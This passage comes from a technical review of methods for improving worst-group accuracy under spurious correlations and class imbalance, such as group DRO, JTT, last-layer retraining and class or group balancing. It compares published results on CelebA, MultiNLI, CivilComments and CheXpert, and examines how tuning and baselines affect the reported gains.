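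Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, derive a general version of this calculation. Their model sees some normally distributed features that depend on the label and others that depend on the attribute. Let $y$ be 1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one, and let $a$ be 1 or −1 for the two attribute values. The formula printed in the paper has a sign error for negative examples. Without it, a group's accuracy is

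$$\text{accuracy}(y,a) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 + y\,a\,\tau\, m_2 + y\,b}{\sqrt{m_1 + \tau^2 m_2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. The constants $m_1$ and $m_2$ measure how easily the features reveal the label and the attribute. The composition of the training data affects accuracy only through $b$, a constant added to every score, and $\tau$, the weight that the model puts on the attribute's features relative to the label's.

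If positives are rare, $b$ is negative, which lowers accuracy on every positive group. A positive correlation between the attribute and the label makes $\tau$ positive, which mainly lowers accuracy on groups where the two disagree. Both effects lower accuracy on blond men in CelebA. Class balancing mostly changes $b$, while group balancing brings both $b$ and $\tau$ to zero.

Some unbalanced mixes work almost as well as a perfectly balanced one. Pan and colleagues calculated the adjusted accuracy for 117,649 mixes of the four groups, with label and attribute equally easy to recognise. The balanced mix reached 92.1%, and a tenth of all the mixes reached at least 91.8%, including some that were far from balanced. The degree of imbalance in a dataset therefore doesn't determine the size of its gap.

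### Telling a threshold gap from poor features

A model that does not use perceived sex can have almost the same worst-group accuracy as the model that used base rates, if blond hair is harder to recognise on men. Suppose blond men's scores centre on 1 instead of 2, and the threshold is 1.87 for everyone. The model then identifies 55% of blond women and 19% of blond men, so its worst-group accuracy is 19%, compared with 17% for the other model.

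Computing the AUROC separately for each demographic group distinguishes the two models. The model that uses base rates has an AUROC of 92% for both women and men, while the model with poor features has 92% for women but only 76% for men.

In a threshold sweep, the researcher moves the threshold from low to high and records each demographic group's true positive and true negative rates. For the model that uses base rates, the best threshold for men gets 84% of each label right, the same as for women. For the model with poor features, the best threshold for men gets only 69% of each label right. Raising that figure would require better features, which might come from more photographs of blond men or from a better network.

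The overall AUROC can't replace this check. In the example, it is 92.1% for a model that ignores perceived sex and 94.6% for the one that uses base rates, because sex helps to rank people when women and men are mixed together. The second model therefore looks better, even though it misses five in six blond men. It also ranks blond men poorly against non-blond women, giving a random blond man a higher score than a random non-blond woman only 67% of the time.

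A model can have equal AUROCs across groups and still rely heavily on the attribute, as the model in the example does with perceived sex. Equal AUROCs mean that a different threshold for each group could close the gap, as may be true of many of the X-ray models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested. But separate thresholds require knowing each person's demographic group when the model is in use, and some people may object to using it this way. Two groups can also have the same AUROC but differently shaped ROC curves, and the sweep would show if the model does worse for one of them at the thresholds that matter.

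### Measures of imbalance and correlation

Besides normalised mutual information, Yang and colleagues use normalised entropy, which measures imbalance. Both build on entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity in bits. For a label $Y$ it is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

Normalised entropy divides the entropy by its largest possible value for that number of labels. It is 1 if all labels are equally common and approaches 0 as the share of examples with a single label approaches 100%. The same measure for the attribute $A$ shows how evenly its values are distributed.

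Mutual information, $I(A;Y)$, is the reduction in uncertainty about the label from learning the attribute. The normalised version is

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)}$$

For CelebA, the group counts give an entropy of 0.608 bits for hair colour and 0.981 bits for perceived sex. The entropy of hair colour is 0.80 bits among women and 0.14 among men, for a weighted average of 0.524 bits. Learning someone's perceived sex therefore removes 0.084 bits of uncertainty about their hair colour, and the normalised mutual information is 2 × 0.084 / (0.608 + 0.981), or about 0.11. For MultiNLI, learning whether the hypothesis contains a listed negation word removes 0.043 of the 1.585 bits of uncertainty about the label, which gives a normalised value of about 0.04. Both normalised values agree with the published figures.

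These values are hard to interpret because the scale is so compressed. If CelebA had no blond men at all, its normalised mutual information would still be only about 0.16, because most women aren't blond either and knowing that someone is a woman leaves the hair colour uncertain. Yang and colleagues also report Cramér's V, another measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, which puts MultiNLI much closer to CelebA:

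| Dataset | Cramér's V | Normalised entropy of label | Normalised entropy of attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| MultiNLI | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| CivilComments | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| CheXpert | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.85 |

CheXpert has a rare label and MultiNLI has a rare attribute, so a method that works on one may be solving a problem the other doesn't have.

None of these measures uses the images or sentences themselves. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can't exploit a correlation with an attribute it can't easily infer from the input. They expect most attributes in their datasets to be easy to infer, which is plausible for a negation word or for sex in a portrait. The measures also leave out how hard the label is to recognise. In the formula from Pan and colleagues, the measures describe the mix of groups but not $m_1$ or $m_2$. A model with excellent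 evidence about hair would gain little from using perceived sex, however strong the correlation.

### Balancing the classes without knowing the groups

One SubpopBench experiment comes close to isolating the effect of class balance. Yang and colleagues trained and tuned models without attribute labels, such as whether an image showed a man or whether a patient was Black. They chose settings and stopping points by accuracy on the worst class in the validation data. Class resampling, which draws examples from each class equally often, could therefore adjust only for the imbalance between classes.

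| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, class resampling | Average accuracy, ERM and resampling | Overall AUROC, ERM and resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 74.3% | 88.6%, 79.6% | 85.4%, 86.3% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 74.1% | 95.0%, 94.1% | 98.4%, 98.4% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 66.8% | 81.0%, 81.5% | 93.6%, 93.9% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 61.0% | 85.4%, 80.4% | 89.8%, 89.3% |

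On CheXpert, resampling raised worst-group accuracy by almost 33 points but overall AUROC by less than one. Accuracy on each label, again inferred from the average and balanced accuracies, rose from about 47% to 78% on X-rays without a finding and fell from about 93% to 80% on those with one. The worst group was 5 points below the average for its label before resampling and 4 points below it afterwards. Nearly all of the improvement was therefore shared by patients of every race and sex. Resampling also made the model classify three times as many ill patients as healthy.

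Much of this change probably came from a different threshold. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, moving the ERM model's threshold so that it classifies 80% of the X-rays with a finding correctly would raise its accuracy on those without one from 47% to about 72%. This would account for 25 of the 31 points without any retraining.

CelebA's overall AUROC did not change. Real hair-colour scores overlap less than those in the example above, but the same calculation applies with the two distributions 2.9 standard deviations apart instead of 2. A model that uses each sex's base rate of blond hair, and recognises blond hair equally well on men and women, has an overall AUROC of 98.4% on the test images. It finds 55% of blond men before class balancing and 76% after. The reported figures are 57.6% and 74.1%.

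The agreement is partly luck. The published averages imply that the ERM model found about 90% of all blond people, compared with 83% in the calculation, perhaps because Yang and colleagues selected models by their accuracy on the worst class. A model that labels people blond this readily should find roughly 70% of blond men if the sexes differed only in base rates. The remaining 12-point shortfall could come from poorer recognition of blond hair on men, errors in the labels, or a poor fit of the normal curves. Separate AUROCs for men and women would help to settle this, but SubpopBench reports only the overall figure.

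Class resampling could hardly have helped on MultiNLI, because its three labels are already equally common. The 0.4-point difference is well within the variation between training runs.

Toxic comments are rare in CivilComments, yet worst-group accuracy fell after resampling. Calculated as for CheXpert, accuracy on toxic comments rose from about 70% to 81%, and accuracy on non-toxic comments fell from about 89% to 80%. The worst group after resampling was probably non-toxic comments that mention Black people, which also had the lowest accuracy among non-toxic comments in Koh and colleagues' breakdown. Resampling raised the toxicity scores of all comments, which improved accuracy for the groups that had been worst but lowered another group's accuracy below theirs.

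Weighting each class by the inverse square root of its size, rather than the inverse, is a milder correction that avoided this. It reached 68.6% on CivilComments, the highest score of any method in this experiment. The best threshold for the worst group can therefore lie between the one that is best for average accuracy and the one that treats both labels equally.

Yang and colleagues also tested which part of a network needs balancing. They split each network into a representation, which turns the input into features, and a final classifier, which turns the features into a prediction. Balancing only the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlation and 11.9 points on those dominated by class imbalance. Balancing only the representation lowered it slightly on both kinds of dataset. The features from ordinary training were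 evidently good enough on these datasets, and the gains came from changing how the classifier used them. On datasets dominated by attribute imbalance, the pattern reversed, but the gain from balancing the representation was only 1.1 points.

### How much of a fairness gain is class balancing

Group resampling draws examples from every group equally often, so it balances both the classes and the attributes within each class. Comparing it with class resampling gives a rough idea of how much the attribute labels add. The table shows the gains in SubpopBench over ERM without attribute labels.

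| Dataset | Gain from class resampling | Gain from group resampling |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 32.6 points | 33.6 points |
| CelebA | 16.5 points | 29.8 points |
| CivilComments | −2.2 points | 10.1 points |
| MultiNLI | 0.4 points | 5.9 points |

On CheXpert, class balancing accounts for nearly all of the gain. Group DRO scored 74.5% with race and sex labels, and 74.7% without them, when it treated each class as a group. A paper that compared only ERM with group DRO could attribute a gain of more than 20 points to protecting racial minorities and women, even though a method with no information about race or sex would have done just as well.

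On CelebA, class balancing accounts for a little over half of the gain from group methods. On CivilComments, full class balancing explains none of the gain, but the milder square-root version gained 5.4 points, about half as much as group resampling. On MultiNLI, any gain from group methods must come from something other than class balancing.

These shares are probably too low. For the models trained with attribute labels, Yang and colleagues picked the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set itself, to find the best each method could achieve. That choice alone raises ERM's worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 62.6% on CelebA and from 41.7% to 50.2% on CheXpert, so part of the apparent benefit of group resampling comes from this selection.

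Idrissi and colleagues ran a similar comparison on three of the datasets, but used attribute labels to select all of the models:

| Dataset | ERM | Class reweighting | Group reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 67.5% | 72.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 68.0% | 69.6% |

Class reweighting provided 3.2 of the 4.6 points gained on CelebA and 6.2 of the 10.7 gained on CivilComments. The CelebA shares are uncertain because scores varied by 2 to 4 points between repeated runs. Class balancing looks better in this CivilComments result than in SubpopBench, but class resampling also reached 68.2% in SubpopBench when Yang and colleagues used identity labels to select the model. Group balance apparently mattered in choosing when to stop training, even though the training balanced only the classes.

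Class balancing can still be worth doing if one kind of error is worse than the other. But that reason would apply even if everyone belonged to the same demographic group, so any resulting improvement is not evidence that a model has stopped relying on an attribute.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, describe a closely related mistake. Demographic groups may have the wrong proportions in the training data, as when a minority makes up 10% of patients in a medical dataset but 30% of the region the model will serve. A fairness constraint may then seem to improve accuracy for the region as a whole, but the gain can come from giving the minority more weight, which simple reweighting would also have done. They propose correcting the proportions in the baseline before measuring how much the fairness method helps or hurts.

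They also find that with limited data the correction should be partial. If the minority's share is $\hat\pi_{\text{tr}}$ in the training data and $\pi_{\text{tgt}}$ in the population of interest, the weight that minimises their bound on the error is

$$\lambda^* = (1-\gamma)\,\pi_{\text{tgt}} + \gamma\,\hat\pi_{\text{tr}}$$

where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the minority has few examples. Full reweighting would make the model depend heavily on those few examples and on whatever is unusual about them.

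Asiaee and Aryan study demographic proportions, not class balance, and they test their method on synthetic data and two standard fairness datasets, neither of which is among the four here. But their rule for choosing a baseline is easy to apply to these four. When the baseline is class resampling instead of ERM, group resampling in SubpopBench gains 1 point on CheXpert, 5.5 on MultiNLI, 12 on CivilComments and 13 on CelebA. On CivilComments, it gains less than 5 points over the square-root version of class resampling.

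## How training methods raise worst-group accuracy

Training with attribute labels can raise worst-group accuracy more than class balancing does, but methods differ in how they use these labels and how many they need.

### Group subsampling and group reweighting

Group subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest. CelebA's smallest group is its 1,387 images of blond men, so the developer keeps all of them and a random 1,387 images from each of the other three groups. That leaves 5,548 images, about 3% of the training set, in which half of the men and half of the women are blond. The developer trains on this subset with ERM.

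Group reweighting keeps all the images but changes how often training uses them. Each draw picks one of the four groups with equal probability, then a random image from that group. In an epoch (as many draws as training images), each blond man comes up about 29 times on average, and each non-blond woman about 0.6 times. Multiplying each example's loss by a weight has the same effect on average.

Both methods need an attribute label for every training example.

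### Group DRO

Group reweighting sets the weights by group size, but a small group can be easy and a large one hard. Group DRO sets them by how badly the model is currently doing on each group. The algorithm by Sagawa and colleagues starts with equal weights $q_g$ that add up to one, then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for each, and draw an example from it.
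2. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on the example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to one again.
4. Change the model's parameters to reduce the loss, with a step proportional to the group's new weight.

In symbols, the third step is

$$q'_g = q_g\, e^{\eta \ell}, \qquad q_g^{\text{new}} = \frac{q'_g}{q'_g + \sum_{h \neq g} q_h}$$

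where $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. Idrissi and colleagues set it to 0.1. Suppose all four CelebA groups have a weight of 0.25, and the algorithm draws a blond man on whom the loss is 2, meaning that the model gave "blond" a probability of only 14%. His group's weight becomes 0.25 × $e^{0.2}$, or 0.305. The weights now add up to 1.055, so dividing by that total leaves blond men with 0.289 and each other group with 0.237.

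One draw barely changes the weights, but the changes compound. If the loss stays at 2 for blond men and 0.05 for the other groups, blond men have 70% of the weight after ten draws from every group. As the model improves on blond men, their loss falls and the weights shift more slowly. If another group's loss rises above theirs, weight moves to that group instead. If $\eta$ were zero, the weights would never change, and the algorithm would reduce to group reweighting.

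Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches the best worst-group loss when the loss is convex, with expected error shrinking in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. This guarantee does not cover neural networks. The method takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of epochs. It needs attribute labels for every training example, but none once the model is in use.

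### Why group DRO at first did no better than ERM

In the original experiments, group DRO had almost no advantage on CelebA or MultiNLI under standard training. It helped only after Sagawa and colleagues added strong regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. They tried penalising large parameter values and stopping training early, after one epoch on CelebA and three on MultiNLI.

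| Dataset and training | ERM, worst group in training | ERM, worst group in testing | Group DRO, worst group in training | Group DRO, worst group in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, standard | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
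| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

A large network can memorise its training examples, including all 1,387 photographs of blond men. Its training loss is then close to zero on every group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce. Giving blond men more weight only multiplies a gradient that is already almost zero. But memorising these photographs doesn't teach the model to recognise blond hair on other men, which is why test accuracy for this group is so low.

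A regularised model can't fit every example, so the training objective determines which ones it gets wrong. A model trained with ERM makes most of its errors on blond men, who hardly affect the average. Group DRO spreads the errors more evenly, and its training accuracy on blond men largely carries over to new photographs.

Waterbirds was a partial exception. Even with standard training, group DRO reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst group, against 60.0% for ERM, although both models fitted the training images perfectly. The two methods can therefore produce different models before the loss vanishes, but Sagawa and colleagues do not discuss this difference.

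They also adjusted group DRO because small groups are easier to memorise. They added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a tuned constant. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for the largest Waterbirds group. In models with a strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, whose smallest group is much larger.

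### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) tries to find the rare groups without attribute labels. It first trains a model with ERM for a few epochs, assuming that a model this early in training relies mainly on the shortcut. The training examples this model gets wrong should therefore be mostly those where the shortcut fails. JTT then trains a second model on data that repeats each of these examples many times.

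Suppose the first model makes errors on CelebA's training images at the rates in the worked example, such as 59% for blond men, and JTT repeats each mistake 50 times:

| Group | Share of original data | Mistakes by the first model | Share of data for the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 44.0% | 2,865 | 39.8% |
| Men, not blond | 41.1% | 669 | 18.7% |
| Women, blond | 14.1% | 3,203 | 33.7% |
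| Men, blond | 0.9% | 818 | 7.8% |

In the original data, the odds of being blond are 15 times as high for women as for men. After JTT repeats the images its first model got wrong, they are twice as high, so perceived sex is a much weaker clue to hair colour. But most of the repeated images show women, and the share of blond people rises from 15% to 42%. Much of what JTT does on CelebA is therefore class balancing. It also repeats many mislabelled images, because a brown-haired man labelled "blond" counts as a mistake when the first model classifies his hair correctly.

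JTT needs no attribute labels to train either model, but it has two extra settings, the length of the first training run and the number of repetitions. Developers usually choose them using attribute labels on the validation data. Without those labels, JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA falls from 81.1% to 40.6% in the results that *SAGE* lists.

### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that ERM learns useful features for both hair and sex, but that the network's last layer, the classifier, puts too much weight on sex. The developer trains a network with ERM, keeps the earlier layers fixed, and fits a new last layer to held-out data in which every group counts equally.

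DFR needs attribute labels only for the held-out data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) use half of CelebA's validation set to retrain the last layer. That half should contain about 91 blond men, so a subset balanced across the four groups has only about 364 images. Building it still requires labelling thousands of validation images, but far fewer than the 162,770 in the training set.

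Despite using so little data, DFR comes close to group DRO in the published results that Wang and colleagues collected. DFR scores 88.3% on CelebA and 70.1% on CivilComments, while group DRO scores 88.9% and 70.0%. This fits the SubpopBench finding that balancing only the final classifier can produce large gains.

Fitting the new last layer to held-out data matters most when the smallest group is tiny. Wang and colleagues fitted a group-balanced last layer on features from their own method, using either the training or the validation data. On Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 images, worst-group accuracy was 92.5% with validation data and 73.8% with training data. On CelebA, where the smallest group has 1,387 images, the difference was less than 2 points.

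Retraining the last layer had also seemed to help when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues first suspected that neural collapse was the reason. In neural collapse, the features of all training examples with the same label shrink towards a single point. The features of held-out examples would not have collapsed, so retraining on them might give a less biased last layer. But on all four datasets that Hill and colleagues tested, collapse either didn't occur or came only after much longer training than usual.

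When the group proportions were varied directly, retraining did not improve on ERM if the held-out data had the same group balance as the training data, but it helped if the held-out data was better balanced. Earlier gains without group labels had apparently come from balancing the groups indirectly. In CelebA, for example, giving the blond and non-blond labels equal weight raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%.

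Automatic feature reweighting, or AFR, achieves this indirect balance by giving more weight to held-out examples that the original model found difficult. If $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct label $y_i$, the weight is

$$\omega_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

where $\beta_{y_i}$ balances the labels and $\gamma$ is a setting. With $\gamma = 4$, an example whose correct label had a probability of 10% gets about 25 times the weight of one with the same label at 90%. With $\gamma = 0$, only the class balancing remains.

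The methods thus need different attribute labels to fit the model:

| Method | Attribute labels needed for fitting |
|---|---|
| ERM, class balancing, JTT | None |
| Group subsampling, group reweighting, group DRO | Every training example |
| DFR | Held-out examples used to fit the last layer |
| AFR | None |

In most published comparisons, researchers also use attribute labels on validation data to choose each method's settings.

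### Simple balancing under equal tuning

The main evidence that complex methods add little to simple balancing comes from Idrissi and colleagues. They compared seven methods on four datasets, trying 50 random combinations of settings, such as learning rate, batch size and regularisation strength, for each method on each dataset. They ran each combination five times, making 7,000 training runs in total, and picked the combination and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation data.

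The table gives the mean test accuracy on the worst group and the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Method | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Waterbirds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 73.5 |
| JTT | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 76.2 |
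| Class subsampling | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 69.6 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 80.5 |

Group subsampling came within 1.7 points of group DRO on average. The three methods that used attribute labels in training had a statistically significant difference only on MultiNLI, where group DRO led by 8.4 points. The two simpler methods both scored higher than group DRO on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Group subsampling took about 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for group DRO.

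JTT did no better on average than class reweighting, which is simpler and, like JTT, needs no attribute labels in training. On CelebA, JTT scored below ERM, and its results varied widely between runs.

Sagawa and colleagues had found a larger advantage for group DRO over group reweighting on CelebA after a smaller search, with worst-group accuracy of 88.9% versus 83.3%. Their ERM model reached only 47.8%, while Idrissi and colleagues' reached 79.7%. ERM's higher accuracy is the main reason group DRO's lead over it was much smaller in the later study.

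Idrissi and colleagues attribute the exception on MultiNLI to how few pairs contain a listed negation word. Only 7% of the training pairs do, so the model must learn most of the task from the rest. Group subsampling keeps 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs, which removes the correlation but also most of the examples of ordinary inference. Group DRO can give more weight to a group with high loss without discarding any pairs.

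The loss of data can't be the whole explanation, because group subsampling discards an even larger share of CelebA and still does well there. MultiNLI must also be harder to learn from a few thousand examples, which is plausible because recognising blond hair is easier than deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. Idrissi and colleagues illustrate their account with one sentence pair that only group DRO classified correctly, but they call the example "cherry-picked".

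The explanation is even weaker for group reweighting, which keeps all the data. Idrissi and colleagues argue that reweighting resembles subsampling when training stops early, because many examples from the large groups are never drawn. But their best MultiNLI model trained for two epochs, which should have covered about two thirds of the pairs without a listed negation word, far more than subsampling keeps.

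They make the same argument for CelebA, saying the best model stopped after three epochs and had seen 44% of the examples in the large groups. But their formula gives 44% after one epoch and 83% after three. Their settings table lists 6.2 epochs for the best model, which would make the figure 97%.

Another reason reweighting fails on MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues found, is that it emphasizes the rare groups too much, at the expense of the others. With six equally weighted groups, pairs with a listed word receive half of the weight, although they are only 7% of the data. Group DRO would give them that much weight only if their losses stayed high.

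### How upsampling can collapse

Simple balancing also depends on how long the model trains. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, studied finetuning, in which developers take a model already trained on general data and train it further on a specific task. They balanced the classes, not the groups, in three ways. Subsampling removed examples from the larger class, upsampling drew examples from the smaller class more often, and upweighting multiplied their loss. (Idrissi and colleagues call upsampling "reweighting".)

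LaBonte and colleagues trained without early stopping until the models had almost completely fitted the training data. On CelebA, this took about three times as many steps as usual. With upsampling and upweighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments fell sharply during training, until it was no better than without class balancing. MultiNLI's classes are already balanced, so it could not be used for this comparison.

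They believe the models overfitted the rare group within the rare class. With class-balanced upsampling on CelebA, each photograph of a blond man comes up nearly six times as often as each photograph of a non-blond person, so a long run repeats the same 1,387 photographs many times. This fits the earlier results on group DRO. Extra weight affects what a model learns while it still makes errors in training, but has little effect once the model has memorised the training set.

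Idrissi and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they looked only at models with weak regularisation and no early stopping. Averaged over their four datasets, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for group subsampling. A result for linear models suggests a reason for the difference. When a straight boundary can separate the labels perfectly, long training with a standard loss leads to the boundary furthest from the nearest examples. Giving those examples more weight does not move the boundary, but removing some of them can.

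Subsampling the classes avoids the repetition but can remove rare examples. In CelebA, the rare group belongs to the smaller class, so the method keeps every blond man and discards only non-blond people. In Waterbirds, one rare group, the 184 landbirds on water, belongs to the larger class, and the method keeps only about 56 of them. LaBonte and colleagues found that class subsampling raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA but lowered it on Waterbirds.

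This doesn't explain why class subsampling scored only 51.2% on CivilComments in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments. They suggest subsampling may have removed examples from the worst group, but class subsampling keeps every toxic comment. The worst group may instead have become non-toxic comments that mention an identity, as probably happened with class resampling in SubpopBench.

LaBonte and colleagues propose a mixture of the two approaches. The developer first removes examples from the larger class until it is, say, three times the size of the smaller one, then upsamples the smaller class until the two are balanced. At this ratio on CivilComments, each toxic comment appears in training three times as often as each remaining non-toxic one, compared with nearly eight times as often with upsampling alone.

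Mixing reached worst-group accuracies of 81.1% on Waterbirds and 77.6% on CivilComments, beating subsampling, upsampling and upweighting on both. The CivilComments score uses four coarse groups, so it isn't comparable with scores on the 16 WILDS groups. On CelebA, mixing reduced the collapse but did not beat subsampling, which reached 74.1%. Because subsampling and upsampling are the two ends of mixing's range, a developer who tries every ratio should rarely do worse than with either method alone.

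Zhang (2025), a master's thesis by one of LaBonte's co-authors titled *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, shows that balancing the groups doesn't prevent the collapse. It occurred with group upsampling and group upweighting on CelebA and CivilComments, and with upweighting on MultiNLI. Zhang describes mixing as consistently better than the standard methods, but the thesis repeats the earlier results, including that subsampling did better on CelebA.

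The collapse also matters for JTT, which assumes that accuracy on rare groups is low early in training and improves later. When LaBonte and colleagues used class-balanced upsampling, that accuracy fell as training continued. They acknowledge that well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent the collapse, so their results are compatible with the high scores for reweighting in the study by Idrissi and colleagues, but they show how much those scores depend on stopping at the right time.

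### What newer methods add

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 have higher published scores than simple balancing, but the comparisons rarely give both the same tuning. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) starts from the average features of each group. In CelebA, the difference between blond men and blond women shows which features reflect sex, and the difference between blond and non-blond people of the same sex shows which reflect hair colour. The method then minimises the worst group's loss while penalising the classifier for relying on the sex features and rewarding it for relying on the hair-colour features. Like group DRO, it needs attribute labels for all the training data.

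Park and colleagues' method reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 89.0% for group DRO and 87.4% for group resampling. They copied the group DRO and group resampling scores from SubpopBench instead of retuning those methods alongside their own, so the 4-point lead over group resampling is an estimate from two separate experiments. A method that penalises large features also scored 91.4%, a figure they took from an earlier paper.

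ProME, a method by Wang and colleagues, has a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. Their table lists 84.3% and 72.0% for group reweighting, but they copied these scores from other studies and describe the table as containing "reported rather than controlled comparisons". Mixing sources can also distort the differences between older methods. The table shows group DRO 4.6 points ahead of group reweighting on CelebA because the two scores come from different studies. The difference was 2.6 points when Idrissi and colleagues tuned both methods equally.

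Wang and colleagues' own controlled experiments suggest that much of ProME's gain comes from DFR. ProME splits the training examples into two sets according to how well their features match their label, and penalises differences in the model's behaviour between the sets. It then applies DFR, fitting a group-balanced last layer to each of several saved versions of the network, and keeps the best one. On Waterbirds, four variants of the first stage differed by 12.2 points before DFR but by only 1.25 after it. The final score was 90.7% without the penalty and 90.3% with it.

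With the last-layer step held constant, choosing the best of several saved versions of the network also raised CelebA's worst-group accuracy, from 86.9% with a single version to 89.3%. That 2.4-point gain is larger than ProME's 1-point lead over the published DFR score, so a fair comparison would let DFR choose from equally many versions of an ordinary ERM network.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares its method with eight others, including group DRO, JTT and DFR, but not with group subsampling or reweighting applied to the whole network. For CelebA, it uses the competing methods' published scores. It gives those methods the same tuning budget as its own only on the two datasets where published scores are missing, one of skin images and one of handwritten digits.

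*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested DFR, group DRO and two other correction methods under a common protocol with true group labels. The improvements varied widely between methods. Group DRO did better relative to the other methods on worst-group accuracy than on adjusted accuracy, the metric the study used to select its models. The ranking therefore depended partly on the metric, even though the study reran all the methods.

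## How tuning, validation labels and pretraining move the score

ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 25.0% in one published experiment and 79.7% in another. Both experiments used the same task and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Papers usually present a new method's score as a gain over ERM, so a weak ERM model makes any method look better.

### One baseline, eight scores

Four studies compared ERM with group DRO on CelebA: those by Sagawa, Idrissi, Yang and their colleagues, and *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022). Izmailov and colleagues tuned group DRO but trained ERM with fixed settings.

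| Study | Training and selection | ERM | Group DRO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 50 epochs, weak penalty | 41.1% | 41.1% | 0 |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 48.9 |
| Sagawa and colleagues | One epoch | 25.0% | 88.3% | 63.3 |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Small search, worst group in validation | 47.8% | 88.9% | 41.1 |
| Izmailov and colleagues | ERM untuned, group DRO tuned | 44% | 91% | 47 |
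| Yang and colleagues | 16 trials, worst class in validation | 57.6% | 68.3% | 10.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | 16 trials, worst group in testing | 62.6% | 89.0% | 26.4 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 50 trials, worst group in validation | 79.7% | 86.9% | 7.2 |

The 68.3% comes from group DRO without attribute labels, with each class treated as a group. With attribute labels and some regularisation or tuning, group DRO always scores between 86.7% and 91%. Its gain over ERM varies almost entirely because the ERM score varies. Comparing the 86.9% from Idrissi and colleagues with the 41.1% from Sagawa and colleagues gives a gain of almost 46 points, but the gain over the ERM model in the Idrissi study is 7 points.

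The ERM models with worst-group accuracies of 41.1%, 37.8% and 25.0% have average accuracies of 94.8%, 95.8% and 94.6%, so average accuracy alone does not show how poorly they perform on their worst groups.

Results vary much less across studies on MultiNLI than on CelebA. ERM's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI is between 65.7% and 67.6% in all four studies. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO raised it by 11.7 points with early stopping, and Idrissi and colleagues found a gain of 10.4 points. This gain is therefore better established than the larger ones on CelebA.

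### Where the difference comes from

Training for one epoch instead of 50 accounts for the lowest score. After one epoch, the ERM model had barely begun to fit the blond men in its training set, and further training helped. Methods that give rare examples more weight instead do better when training stops early. When Izmailov and colleagues replaced the last version of each model with the one that did best on the worst validation group, the CelebA score rose from 46% to 77% for class reweighting, from 49% to 84% for group reweighting and from 66% to 91% for group DRO. Training every method for the same number of epochs therefore favours some methods over others.

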